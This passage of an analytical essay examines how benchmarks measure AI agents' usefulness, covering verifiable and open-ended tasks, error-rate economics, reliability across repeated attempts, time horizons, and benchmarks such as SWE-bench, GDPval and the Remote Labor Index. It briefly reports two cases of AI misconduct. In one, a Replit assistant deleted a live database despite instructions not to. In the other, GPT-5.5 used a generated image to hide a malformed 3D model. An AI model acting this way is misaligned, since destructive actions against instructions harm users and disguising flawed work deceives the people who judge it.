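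*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) describes how contributors to Terminal Bench, a set of difficult computing jobs for agents, try to avoid these errors. Bercovich lists "verifiable" and "difficult" as separate requirements, and gives a useful test of whether a task's criterion is clear: if two experts each wrote a check from the description alone, anyone who passed one should also pass the other. The address change would probably meet this standard, but "Make this game more fun" would not, and Bercovich rejects such tasks because their grading is subjective. A benchmark built to these rules may contain very hard tasks, but it provides little evidence about work that takes a lot of effort to check.

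Bercovich warns that checks are often too strict because the author builds them around one solution. A test might require a software library that the task never mentioned, and so fail a program that works without it. OpenAI distrusts tests from open-source projects for a similar reason. Developers wrote them to confirm one specific change, and another correct change may not pass them. A check can also be too weak in ways that are hard to notice. Doshi and Moore (2025), in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, give the example of code that simulates a market. It may run without errors, but someone still has to confirm that it contains the right assumptions about how the market works.

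Benchmark designers can also set a pass mark for open-ended work, so a pass rate doesn't show that the underlying task is sufficiency-based. One Terminal Bench task, quoted in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), is to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The new code must give the same answers as the old and run at least 5,000 times faster. A version that is 50,000 times faster gets no extra credit, however useful the extra speed would be to someone analysing large networks. Other designers use human work as the pass mark. Faisal's *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley deleted the key code from 48 published computer science projects and gave agents five hours to write something better than the original. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed on 28.

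### Code that passes and code that people accept

Software has some of the best evidence on how far a check can be from the real criterion, because projects have both automated tests and maintainers, who decide which proposed code changes (pull requests) to accept. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, has 500 real issues from open-source projects. An issue counts as solved if the model's change passes the project's tests.

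METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 pull requests by AI models as they would in real life. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they would have accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%.

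After that adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these were correct but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the original problem. In this sample, the tests were much more often too lenient than too strict. Maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid changes for only one of those issues.

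The models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The comparison also favored the models in one way, because the maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a change include its own tests. METR found that the acceptance rate was improving more slowly than the pass rate, but that result is weak and mostly disappears when the sample includes only the leading model at each date. Newer models might well have a smaller gap between the two rates.

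Whether code rejected for poor style was good enough depends on whose criterion counts. A user who wants a bug gone may be satisfied once the program works. The maintainer has to read and modify the code for years, so they may still consider a working fix unfinished.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, designed a benchmark around the maintainer's criterion. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June as a move "from correctness to quality". For the second, released in October, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion and otherwise earns a weighted total for how well it does on the rest, which is the value curve of a mixed task. In *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes an intermediate version,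 Epoch AI says the graders' rubric covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, tidiness and the project's conventions.

The new version puts more weight on thoroughness. In one kind of task, the instructions mention a bug in one part of the program, and a related part has the same bug. A change that fixes only the mentioned bug would pass a test written for that bug, but a maintainer would want both fixed.

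When Cognition published the results on October 27, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 17.7%. Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points on version 1.1 to almost 28 on the new version. Based on the formula above, stricter criteria could widen the gap, but the tasks are also larger, so the criteria may not be the whole reason. On November 9, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison. The score averages partial marks for quality with zeros for solutions that failed a blocking criterion, so it isn't the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge.

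FrontierCode's graders apply criteria that maintainers wrote in advance, and the maintainers don't decide whether to merge each solution themselves. FrontierCode is therefore still a check, though a more demanding one than a project's own tests. Maintainers' past decisions would have been an imperfect standard too. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project originally accepted, and reviews of the accepted changes often found subtle cases that those changes handled badly. In one review, an AI agent found a security hole that the project's maintainers had missed.

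## How reliable must a model be on a task that is either done or not done?

A customer's address is either recorded correctly or it isn't, but a firm that uses a model to update thousands of addresses must also consider how many will be wrong. If the model gets 97% right, about 300 of every 10,000 updates will be wrong. A stronger model that gets 99% right will make about 100 errors. Its correct records are no better than the first model's, but if each wrong record costs the firm $60 in lost parcels and complaints, switching saves about $12,000 per 10,000 updates.

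A model that never failed would save $18,000 compared with the first one, or $1.80 per update, which is the most any model could save. If the model in use already fails only once in a thousand updates, one that never failed would save another six cents per update.

### The error rate a firm can accept

Clerks make mistakes too, so the model doesn't have to be perfect to replace one. Suppose a clerk costs w per update and gets a share h of them wrong, while the model costs c and gets a share e wrong. An error that nobody catches costs L. The average cost of an update is then w + hL with the clerk and c + eL with the model, so the model is no more expensive as long as:

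e ≤ h + (w − c)/L

The last term is the firm's saving on each update as a fraction of the cost of an error. If the clerk costs $2 and gets 1% of updates wrong, and the model costs 5 cents, the limits are:

| Cost of an undetected error | Highest acceptable error rate for the model |
|---|---|
| $6 | 33.5% |
| $60 | 4.25% |
| $600 | 1.33% |
| $6,000 | 1.03% |

If errors cost little, the firm can accept many of them to save on wages, but if each one costs $6,000, the model's low price hardly matters and the model must be about as accurate as the clerk. In a note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026) says that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, because reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify. In this example, the firm needs a 98% success rate when an error costs $195.

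The formula depends as much on the clerk's error rate as on the model's, and few firms are likely to have measured the clerk's. If each error costs $6,000 and clerks actually get 3% of updates wrong, the limit is 3.03%, almost three times as high as in the table.

The formula also assumes that the model's errors cost as much as the clerk's. A clerk might mistype a house number, but an agent with access to the whole database can do far more damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. If the model's average error costs $120 and the clerk's still costs $60, the limit falls from 4.25% to about 2.1%. An average is a poor guide if a single error could ruin the firm. For a similar reason, the paper leaves harmful actions out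 of its overall reliability score and reports them separately.

### What review costs

The 5 cents covers only the model, and many firms also pay people to check its work. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a 2026 guide for managers, estimates that when an agent does customer service for a bank, human oversight often makes up 70–75% of the variable cost and tokens 20–25%. Halving the price of tokens would cut the variable cost by about an eighth at most. The estimate is the consulting firm's own and covers only one task; writing code, for example, uses many more tokens.

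Let r be the cost of reviewing one update and d the share of errors that the reviewer catches. If somebody reviews every update, the average cost with the model is c + r + (1 − d)eL. Review pays for itself when deL, the cost of the errors it prevents, is more than r. McKinsey gives no figure for d, so the numbers here are only an illustration. If review costs 50 cents and catches 80% of errors, and the model gets 3% of updates wrong, the average costs per update are:

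| | An error costs $60 | An error costs $600 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | $2.60 | $8.00 |
| Clerk with review | $2.62 | $3.70 |
| Model alone | $1.85 | $18.05 |
| Model with review | $0.91 | $4.15 |

When an error costs $60, the model is cheap enough to use without review, but review still halves the cost. When an error costs $600, the model alone is much too expensive. With review it costs about half as much as the clerk alone, which looks like a good reason to automate. But the clerk with review is cheaper still, so the firm should keep the clerk and hire the reviewer. (The table leaves out the cost of correcting the errors that reviewers find, which would add about 5 cents to the reviewed model if each correction cost $2.)

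Reviewing everything may be impractical. McKinsey expects experts to review 10–20% of the runs of an agent that signs up new bank customers. If a firm reviewed a random 15% of its address changes, and reviewers caught 80% of the errors they saw, they would stop only 12% of all errors. Reviewing a small share works much better if the firm can tell which changes are likely to be wrong.

The model's own confidence might help the firm choose which updates to review. Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to rate their confidence after each task. Newer models' average confidence is closer to their actual success rate, but the firm needs confidence to be lower when the model has failed than when it has succeeded. Models have generally become better at this on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents change bookings and issue refunds.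 They haven't noticeably improved on GAIA, whose tasks involve searching the web and working with files, and some of the newest models do worse there than older ones.

Better models could also make review harder. Bowman (2026), in *Against Vibes*, argues that models produce plausible output by design, so as they improve, their remaining errors may be subtler and people may trust them too much to notice. Bowman predicts this but has no measurements of it. Suppose a new model makes errors in 1.5% of updates instead of 3%, but reviewers catch only half of them instead of 80%. The share of updates with an undetected error then rises from 0.6% to 0.75%. A firm could measure its own catch rate by planting known errors among the updates and counting how many the reviewers find.

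### Errors over many steps

Even an address change takes several steps. The agent has to find the customer, work out which address is the new one, enter it in the right field and save the record. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and any failure spoils the result, the job succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a ten-step job succeeds 90% of the time and a fifty-step job only 61%. A twenty-step job succeeds 99% of the time only if each step succeeds 99.95% of the time.

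In McKinsey's illustration of how a bank might open an account, five to seven agents share the work, and two to four teams of people oversee them. If seven agents each did their part correctly 98% of the time, they would open only 87% of accounts without a mistake. McKinsey still estimates that the total cost per customer, including human oversight, could fall from about $50–150 to about $10–30.

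The pⁿ formula often underestimates a job's chance of success, because agents can correct themselves. An agent that rereads the record after saving it may notice a missing postcode. If it fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, a 99% success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and a fifty-step job succeeds 95% of the time. The formula also treats failures as independent. If a few confusing emails cause most of the mistakes, the other jobs will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

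### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Similar arithmetic applies when an agent repeats the same task. Researchers use pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all of them do. Pass@k is useful when someone can pick out the good attempt and discard the rest, as with a proof that a computer can verify. Pass^k is useful when every attempt has consequences. If an agent succeeds in s out of n trials of a task, the usual estimate is:

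pass^k = (s choose k) / (n choose k)

This is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes.

*AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents in simulated conversations, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The formula gives a pass^8 of 1/45, and the paper concludes that eight users in a row have only a 2.2% chance of all being served well. Ten trials are too few to support that conclusion. An agent with a true success rate of 80% has a 17% chance of eight successes in a row. The formula would have given 20% if the agent had succeeded in nine of the ten trials, and 100% if it had succeeded in all ten. The estimate becomes useful only as an average over many tasks.

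*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop and office programs. In ten runs of each task, an agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% every time. For the 42% of tasks that it solved in some runs but not all, a single successful trial would have given a false impression of the agent's reliability.

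In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70% of single runs and solved 61% of the tasks in all three of three runs. If it had had the same 70% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 35% of them all three times, so its failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar pattern for GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Concentrated failures are less of a problem if the firm can recognise in advance which tasks the model is likely to fail, because it can give those to a person.

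Agents became more consistent when Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to say explicitly what counted as success. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 67% for Claude. They took the extra detail from the benchmark's own scoring programs, so the agents may have learned what the check looked for as well as what the user wanted. Removing the randomness in how models choose words helped less, making two smaller models more consistent and a third less so. Cosmetic changes to the computer's screen reduced Claude's share from 61% to 56%.

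In the break-even formula, e must be the share of single attempts that fail, not one of these pass^k figures, because most customers ask for a given address change only once. Pass^k is more useful for judging whether an agent that succeeded in a trial will succeed again.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of new models brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Error rates still fell, because they define reliability separately from accuracy, which rose substantially. Their score for consistent outcomes, for example, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that fails a task every time scores a perfect 1, while one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, even though a firm changing addresses would prefer the second agent.

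Rabanser and colleagues also report more direct evidence about record-keeping from τ-bench. The newest models broke the fewest rules, but every model's most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers suggest that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant, because a person approves its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

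Consistent failures persist in newer models. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks and counts a task as reliably solved only if every decision is correct in all three attempts. In one group of tasks, 11 of the 13 agents didn't reliably solve any, and the best agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, solved 11%. In another group, GPT-6 Astra reliably solved every task it solved at all. The firm would learn little about GPT-6 Astra by repeating a test on those tasks, because the results would nearly always be the same.

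### How long a task can be

Models usually fail more often on longer tasks. METR measures this with the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. METR times experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the model's success rate at each length. The same curve gives a much shorter horizon at 80% success. METR's figures for GPT-5, quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, are 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

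Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, extended the calculation to higher success rates. On METR's curve at the time, the horizon shrank roughly in proportion to the odds of success. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, 80% means 4 to 1, and 99% means 99 to 1. A model with a horizon of an hour at 50% therefore had about 15 minutes at 80% and less than a minute at 99%. GPT-5's curve is slightly steeper, because its horizon falls 5.5-fold between 50% and 80%. The table includes the two success rates that the firm needs for its address changes:

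| Success rate required | One-hour model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 95.75% (an error costs $60) | 2.7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 98.67% (an error costs $600) | 48 seconds | 41 seconds |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 29 seconds |

If an address change takes a clerk three minutes, GPT-5 would be only just reliable enough when an error costs $60, and not nearly reliable enough when it costs $600. You can't tell this from its 50% time horizon, which is more than two hours.

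The last three rows extend the curve beyond what METR's data can support. METR says its tasks are too few and too imperfect to estimate a 99% horizon. Even the 80% figure isn't fully independent of the 50% one, because the curve has only two adjustable parameters. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that depends on reading a computer screen than for software. People fail too, and Ho notes that METR's human experts completed only about half of the hour-long tasks they attempted, though many of them gave up or lacked the right expertise.

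Horizons have grown a lot since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. METR has warned since May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is getting harder. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon, which would mean they grow about as fast but remain far shorter. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% and a curve as steep as GPT-5's would have a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes.

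Models seem to succeed less often in real work than benchmarks suggest. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, summarises figures from *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on its use of its own agents. Without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success and finds that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. The benchmark estimates are extrapolated from a general index of capability, so these ratios are rough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six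 current models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

### What 44 invoices can establish

A firm therefore has to test models on its own work, and the size of the test matters. In *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026), written for the World Economic Forum, Rui Yang Teo describes a test that Teo and a co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with a company that processes more than $75 billion of supplier invoices a year. They built a system of agents that investigates invoice errors, resolves those it can and passes the rest to a person. They tried four configurations of models on the same 44 invoices.

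The premium configuration, which used the strongest reasoning model available and a premium document reader, resolved 40 of the 44 invoices (91%) without human help. A budget configuration resolved 42 (95%), and a mid-tier configuration resolved all 44. The fourth configuration kept the premium reasoning model but used a cheaper document reader. It needed about 68% more computation per invoice because the reasoning model had to clean up messier text first.

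Every failure happened when the system was looking for duplicate invoices, which meant weighing five competing rules at once. Teo's explanation is that the strongest model deliberated too much and hedged on borderline matches that simpler models flagged. If the system passed a doubtful invoice to a person, the failure took a few minutes of that person's time, but if it let the company pay the same invoice twice, the company could have lost the full amount. A configuration that resolves fewer invoices by itself could therefore be cheaper if it passes the right ones to a person.

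Teo also compared running the agents in a fixed order with having a supervising agent that could send work back for another attempt. The supervised version was slower and used more computation, but resolved the same invoices. Teo notes that the test invoices had clearly defined errors, and that a second attempt might help more with ambiguous ones.

The mid-tier configuration's perfect score on 44 cases rules out error rates above about 6.6% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A system with a true error rate of e has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure, and for 44 cases that chance is 5% when e is about 6.6%. If invoices had the same costs as the address changes, the firm couldn't be confident that the mid-tier configuration met even the 4.25% limit for $60 errors. The premium configuration's four failures are consistent with a true error rate from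 about 2.5% to 22%.

The gap between the two could be chance. Since the mid-tier configuration resolved everything, their results differed on only four invoices. If the two were equally reliable, each of those four would be like a coin toss, and all four would favour the same configuration one time in eight. Comparing the best and worst of several configurations makes such a gap even more likely. Teo acknowledges that the sample is small and doesn't present the results as a final ranking. The results are a good reason not to assume that the most expensive configuration will be the most accurate, but weak evidence that it is the least accurate.

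The number of cases a test needs rises quickly as the acceptable error rate falls:

| Error rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Cases needed if none fails |
|---|---|
| 4.25% | 69 |
| 1.33% | about 225 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If a model passes every task in a test, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about three divided by the number of tasks. Showing an error rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 tasks without a failure. METR similarly estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 tasks at each length, and says they would have to be very diverse, or the test could miss the kind of task on which the model fails. Rabanser and colleagues had only 26 usable τ-bench tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Even an agent that solved all 26 could have an error rate of almost 11% on other requests of the same kind. They ran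 each task five times, which gives a better idea of how the agent handles those 26 requests but doesn't test it on any others.

The table gives the smallest possible tests, and a good model could easily fail them. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, well under the 1.33% limit, has only about a one-in-three chance of getting 225 updates right in a row. On a test of 1,000 updates, it would typically make about five errors, few enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 1.1%.

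The firm could take 1,000 old requests from its files and compare the model's updates with the clerks'. But if clerks get 1% of updates wrong, about ten of the old records will contain errors. A model that handled all ten correctly would appear to have made ten mistakes. With its five real mistakes added, its apparent error rate would be 1.5%, and the firm would reject a model that makes half as many errors as its clerks.

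## How good must a model be when the result can always be better?

A company that sells a product online could keep improving its sales page for years, but at some point it has to publish one. A lawyer's argument has to be ready by the hearing. An open-ended task has no completion criterion to mark the end of the work, so somebody has to choose a standard. Four are in common use:

| Standard | What it means for the sales page |
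|---|---|
| Acceptable | The company would publish the page without edits |
| As good as an average worker's | The page sells about as well as a typical copywriter's |
| Preferred to an expert's | A judge who doesn't know who wrote which page picks the model's over an expert's |
| Best available | No other page the company could get would sell more |

An acceptable page is enough if the company would otherwise have no page at all. If it is considering replacing its copywriter, it has to compare the model's pages with the copywriter's. If rivals sell a similar product, it may need the best page it can get, and that standard rises whenever anyone finds a better way to write one.

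The standards don't always become stricter in this order. METR's maintainers would have rejected about a third of the human code changes they reviewed, so work can match a competent person's and still be unacceptable.

### When another improvement is worth paying for

In addition to the four standards, the company needs an economic rule to decide how much to spend on a better page. The rule is to keep improving the page as long as the next improvement adds more value than it costs. Suppose 1,000,000 people will see the page, 2.0% of them will buy, and the company makes $30 on each purchase. Better copy that raises the share to 2.1% brings in 21,000 purchases instead of 20,000, so it is worth $30,000. On a page with only 10,000 visitors, the same improvement is worth $300, which might be less than the cost of paying someone to read the new draft.

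Later improvements are usually smaller. If each round of revision costs $5,000, including staff time, the figures might look like this:

| Round | Share of visitors who buy | Added value | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00% to 2.10% | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | 2.10% to 2.13% | $9,000 | $5,000 |
| 3 | 2.13% to 2.14% | $3,000 | $5,000 |

The company should stop after the second round, even though a third would produce a better page. The task is still open-ended, because its value curve is rising when the work stops. If the number of visitors doubled, the third round would be worth $6,000 and the company should do it.

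The company doesn't know these percentages in advance and may have trouble measuring them afterwards. It could test the new page by showing it to some visitors and the old page to others. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.1%, at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 315,000 visitors for each version. The visitors who saw the old page would make about 315 fewer purchases than if they had seen the new one, so the test would cost around $9,450. Detecting the third round's gain would take about 33 million visitors per version, far more than the page will ever have.

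Agents can now spend money to improve a model. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes FrontierML, a benchmark of 21 machine-learning tasks in which an agent must produce a working model with $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing power. Stronger agents reliably got better results with larger budgets. Whether spending $200 instead of $50 is justified depends on how much the improvement is worth to the model's users, which the benchmark score doesn't measure.

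A company can count the sales from a sales page, but a lawyer has one hearing and will never know how a different argument would have done. For most open-ended tasks, people therefore judge the work itself by rating it, comparing it with someone else's or checking it against a list.

### Three bars on one scale

Mertens and colleagues used ratings and covered by far the widest range of work. They used GPT-4 to pick tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in their jobs, on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic cases of each task. The published results cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 cases.

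Five of the 41 models answered each case, in no more than 700 words. Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation then scored all five answers, without being told that models had written them. On the nine-point scale, 1 to 3 meant that the answer was not useful, and 4 to 6 that it was useful after editing. The top three scores are the bars, shown here with the study's projections for 2030:

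| Bar | Score needed | Share of all answers | Projected share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 7 | 60.0% | 88–97% |
| Average worker's quality | 8 | 49.7% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker's | 9 | 27.0% | 78–91% |

Only about 10% of answers scored exactly 7, so a usable answer was usually at least as good as an average worker's, and 45% of usable answers were better. For this kind of work, the step from unusable to usable seems to have been larger than the step from usable to average.

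The third column is based on models released between June 2023 and August 2025, which improved quickly. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, leading models gave answers that were at least minimally sufficient roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025.

The projections extend the trend among leading models. Their ranges reflect task length, with longer tasks at the lower end. Mertens and colleagues regard the projections as an upper bound, because the growth in computing power behind the trend may slow. The projections apply only to text tasks where the prompt contains everything the model needs. If they are roughly right, the gap between the lowest and highest bars will shrink from 33 percentage points to around 6 to 10, and a firm's choice of bar will matter much less.

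That would partly result from where the scale ends. Mertens and colleagues call the outputs of these tasks "inherently open-ended", yet they score them with bars. Bars can be reasonable for open-ended tasks, but the highest one here is an average worker's output. A sales page slightly better than an average copywriter's scores 9, the same as the best sales page ever written. If nine in ten answers score 9 in 2030, the scores will be little help to a firm choosing a model to outsell a good competitor.

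The raters also had no average worker's answer to compare each output with. They judged it by their own idea of what a manager would think, and people may differ a lot in how good they believe their colleagues are.

### Preferred to an expert's work

A direct comparison avoids that problem. For OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience. The professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a customer, and supplied finished examples. Other experts in the same occupation then read each request and ranked two or more unlabelled results. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and each comparison took the graders more than an hour.

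When the benchmark came out, graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. A model exactly as good as the experts would win half of the comparisons that weren't ties, and GPT-5.2 Pro won about 70% of them, so the 74% doesn't mean that it was three-quarters of the way to matching an expert.

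The choice of standard also changes the gap between models. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, had 50% wins and 21% ties. The two models are 3 points apart if matching the expert is enough, but 10 points apart if the work has to be better than the expert's.

Patwardhan and colleagues say the method has no upper limit, because if models start beating the experts every time, a strong model's work can replace the experts' work as the baseline. This suits open-ended tasks well but the price quote less well, because a correct quote can't become more correct. Similarly, Brand and Burnham prefer to count wins and ties together because some tasks may leave little room to improve on the human's work.

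When both results are correct, graders may choose the one that looks nicer. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Telling GPT-5 to check its work, including how its files looked on the page, raised its win rate by 5 points. Appearance is part of a sales page's value, but it should probably matter little for the quote. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, as you'd expect if they care about different things.

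Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a version called GDPval-AA that leaves out the human work. A model compares other models' results in pairs, and each model receives an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter item, gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861 on the second version, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. These ratings help people find the best model available, but they can't show whether either model's work is better than an expert's or good enough to use.

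### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them from the platform Upwork. The projects include animations, product designs, floor plans and music. The median completion time was 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's.

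The judges give one of three scores. The lowest is for work that a "reasonable client" would not accept because it falls short of the freelancer's or is of much lower quality. The middle score is for work that a client would accept and that meets the brief as well as the freelancer's. The highest is for work that is also better overall. The benchmark's main result, the automation rate, is the share of projects that get one of the top two scores.

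This combines two of the standards, acceptability and parity with a professional, but no score covers work that falls between them. If an agent's logo is slightly worse than the freelancer's but a client would still accept it, neither of the lower two scores fits. If judges gave such work the lowest score, the automation rate would be lower than the share of work that clients would accept.

The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% (the score was 16.1% when Clark reported it in *Import AI 464* (2026)). In Anthropic's November comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8% (Hinchcliffe, *The Looming Labor Cliff*, 2026). The benchmark has 240 projects, so the last two models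 are about one project apart, but Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be chance.

Some of the increase since 2025 comes from more favorable test conditions. The first agents had an hour and a budget of $30 per project. Agents in the July tests had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also acted as a demanding client and sent work back until it accepted the result or the money ran out. This is also a stopping rule, but it compares the work with a standard rather than weighing the next improvement against its cost.

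Many of the early failures had little to do with fine judgments of quality. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that 35.7% of failed projects were incomplete and 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. The most common problem, at 45.6%, was work that looked amateurish, and some projects failed in more than one way. Most of these projects are mixed tasks, since a client can't use an animation that stops halfway through, however good it looks.

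Fable 5's attempt at designing an engagement ring shows that a result can improve a lot and still not be good enough. The client wanted a new 3D model of a ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's design was much better than earlier models' designs, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and the Center for AI Safety says a client would not have accepted it. The improvement might still have been valuable to a firm that only wanted a sketch to discuss with a jeweller.

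The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an agent. It adjusted the agent's pass mark until the agent passed about 3% of older models' projects, as the human judges had. The agent then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D file would have seen that the 3D model was malformed. The agent still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order. It could therefore help a firm choose the best available model, but not judge whether a client will accept the work.

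### How 74% and 4% can both be right

In February 2026, the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Someone who had seen only one of these scores would conclude either that models were better than most experts or that they could do hardly any paid work.

The different tasks probably explain more of this than the different standards, which are closer than they sound. Both scores count the model's work as a success if it is at least as good as a professional's. But GDPval mostly involves research and writing that produces text or office documents, while most projects in the Remote Labor Index produce visual or audio work. Brand and Burnham note that models were generally weaker at such work and that the agents lacked some of the usual software, such as Photoshop, which doesn't run on the Linux system they used.

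Brand and Burnham also mention length, since the freelance projects took 29 hours on average and GDPval's tasks took seven. Length is probably a smaller part of the explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer. In the tasks Mertens and colleagues studied, a tenfold increase in length lowered the success rate by only about 7 points, a much smaller drop than METR found for software.

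In a straight comparison, the better of two results wins even if both are useless. If a model and a lawyer each wrote an argument that relied on a repealed law, graders could still prefer the model's. The Remote Labor Index also requires the work to be acceptable, and its human examples come from professionals who were paid for them, so models get fewer easy wins.

Judges also seem to agree far more often about the freelance projects (94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval), but this is weak evidence that they share an idea of what a client would accept, because almost every project failed. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement will be a better test now that the best model passes 41.3%.

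Both benchmarks give the model a complete brief and one attempt, but clients often change their minds or leave things out, so neither benchmark measures the share of a job that a model can do. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. Even a second freelancer's work would fall short of the first's on some projects, so the human level on either benchmark is below 100%.

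### What a rubric can check

Expert comparisons are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a rubric, a list of conditions with points for each. Graders who disagree about whether a legal argument is good will mostly agree on whether it cites a decision of the right court, replies to the other side's main objection, and asks for a remedy the judge can grant. Adding up the points gives a score that different graders, or a model, can reproduce.

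Checking answers against a rubric works best when much of their value lies in facts. Brand and Burnham describe APEX-Agents, a benchmark with tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In one task, the model must decide whether the data exposed in a particular breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The rubric lists facts that the answer should contain, and a language model checks for them. Brand and Burnham consider this method reasonable because the conditions are fairly objective. The best model scored 30% on the benchmark in February 2026.

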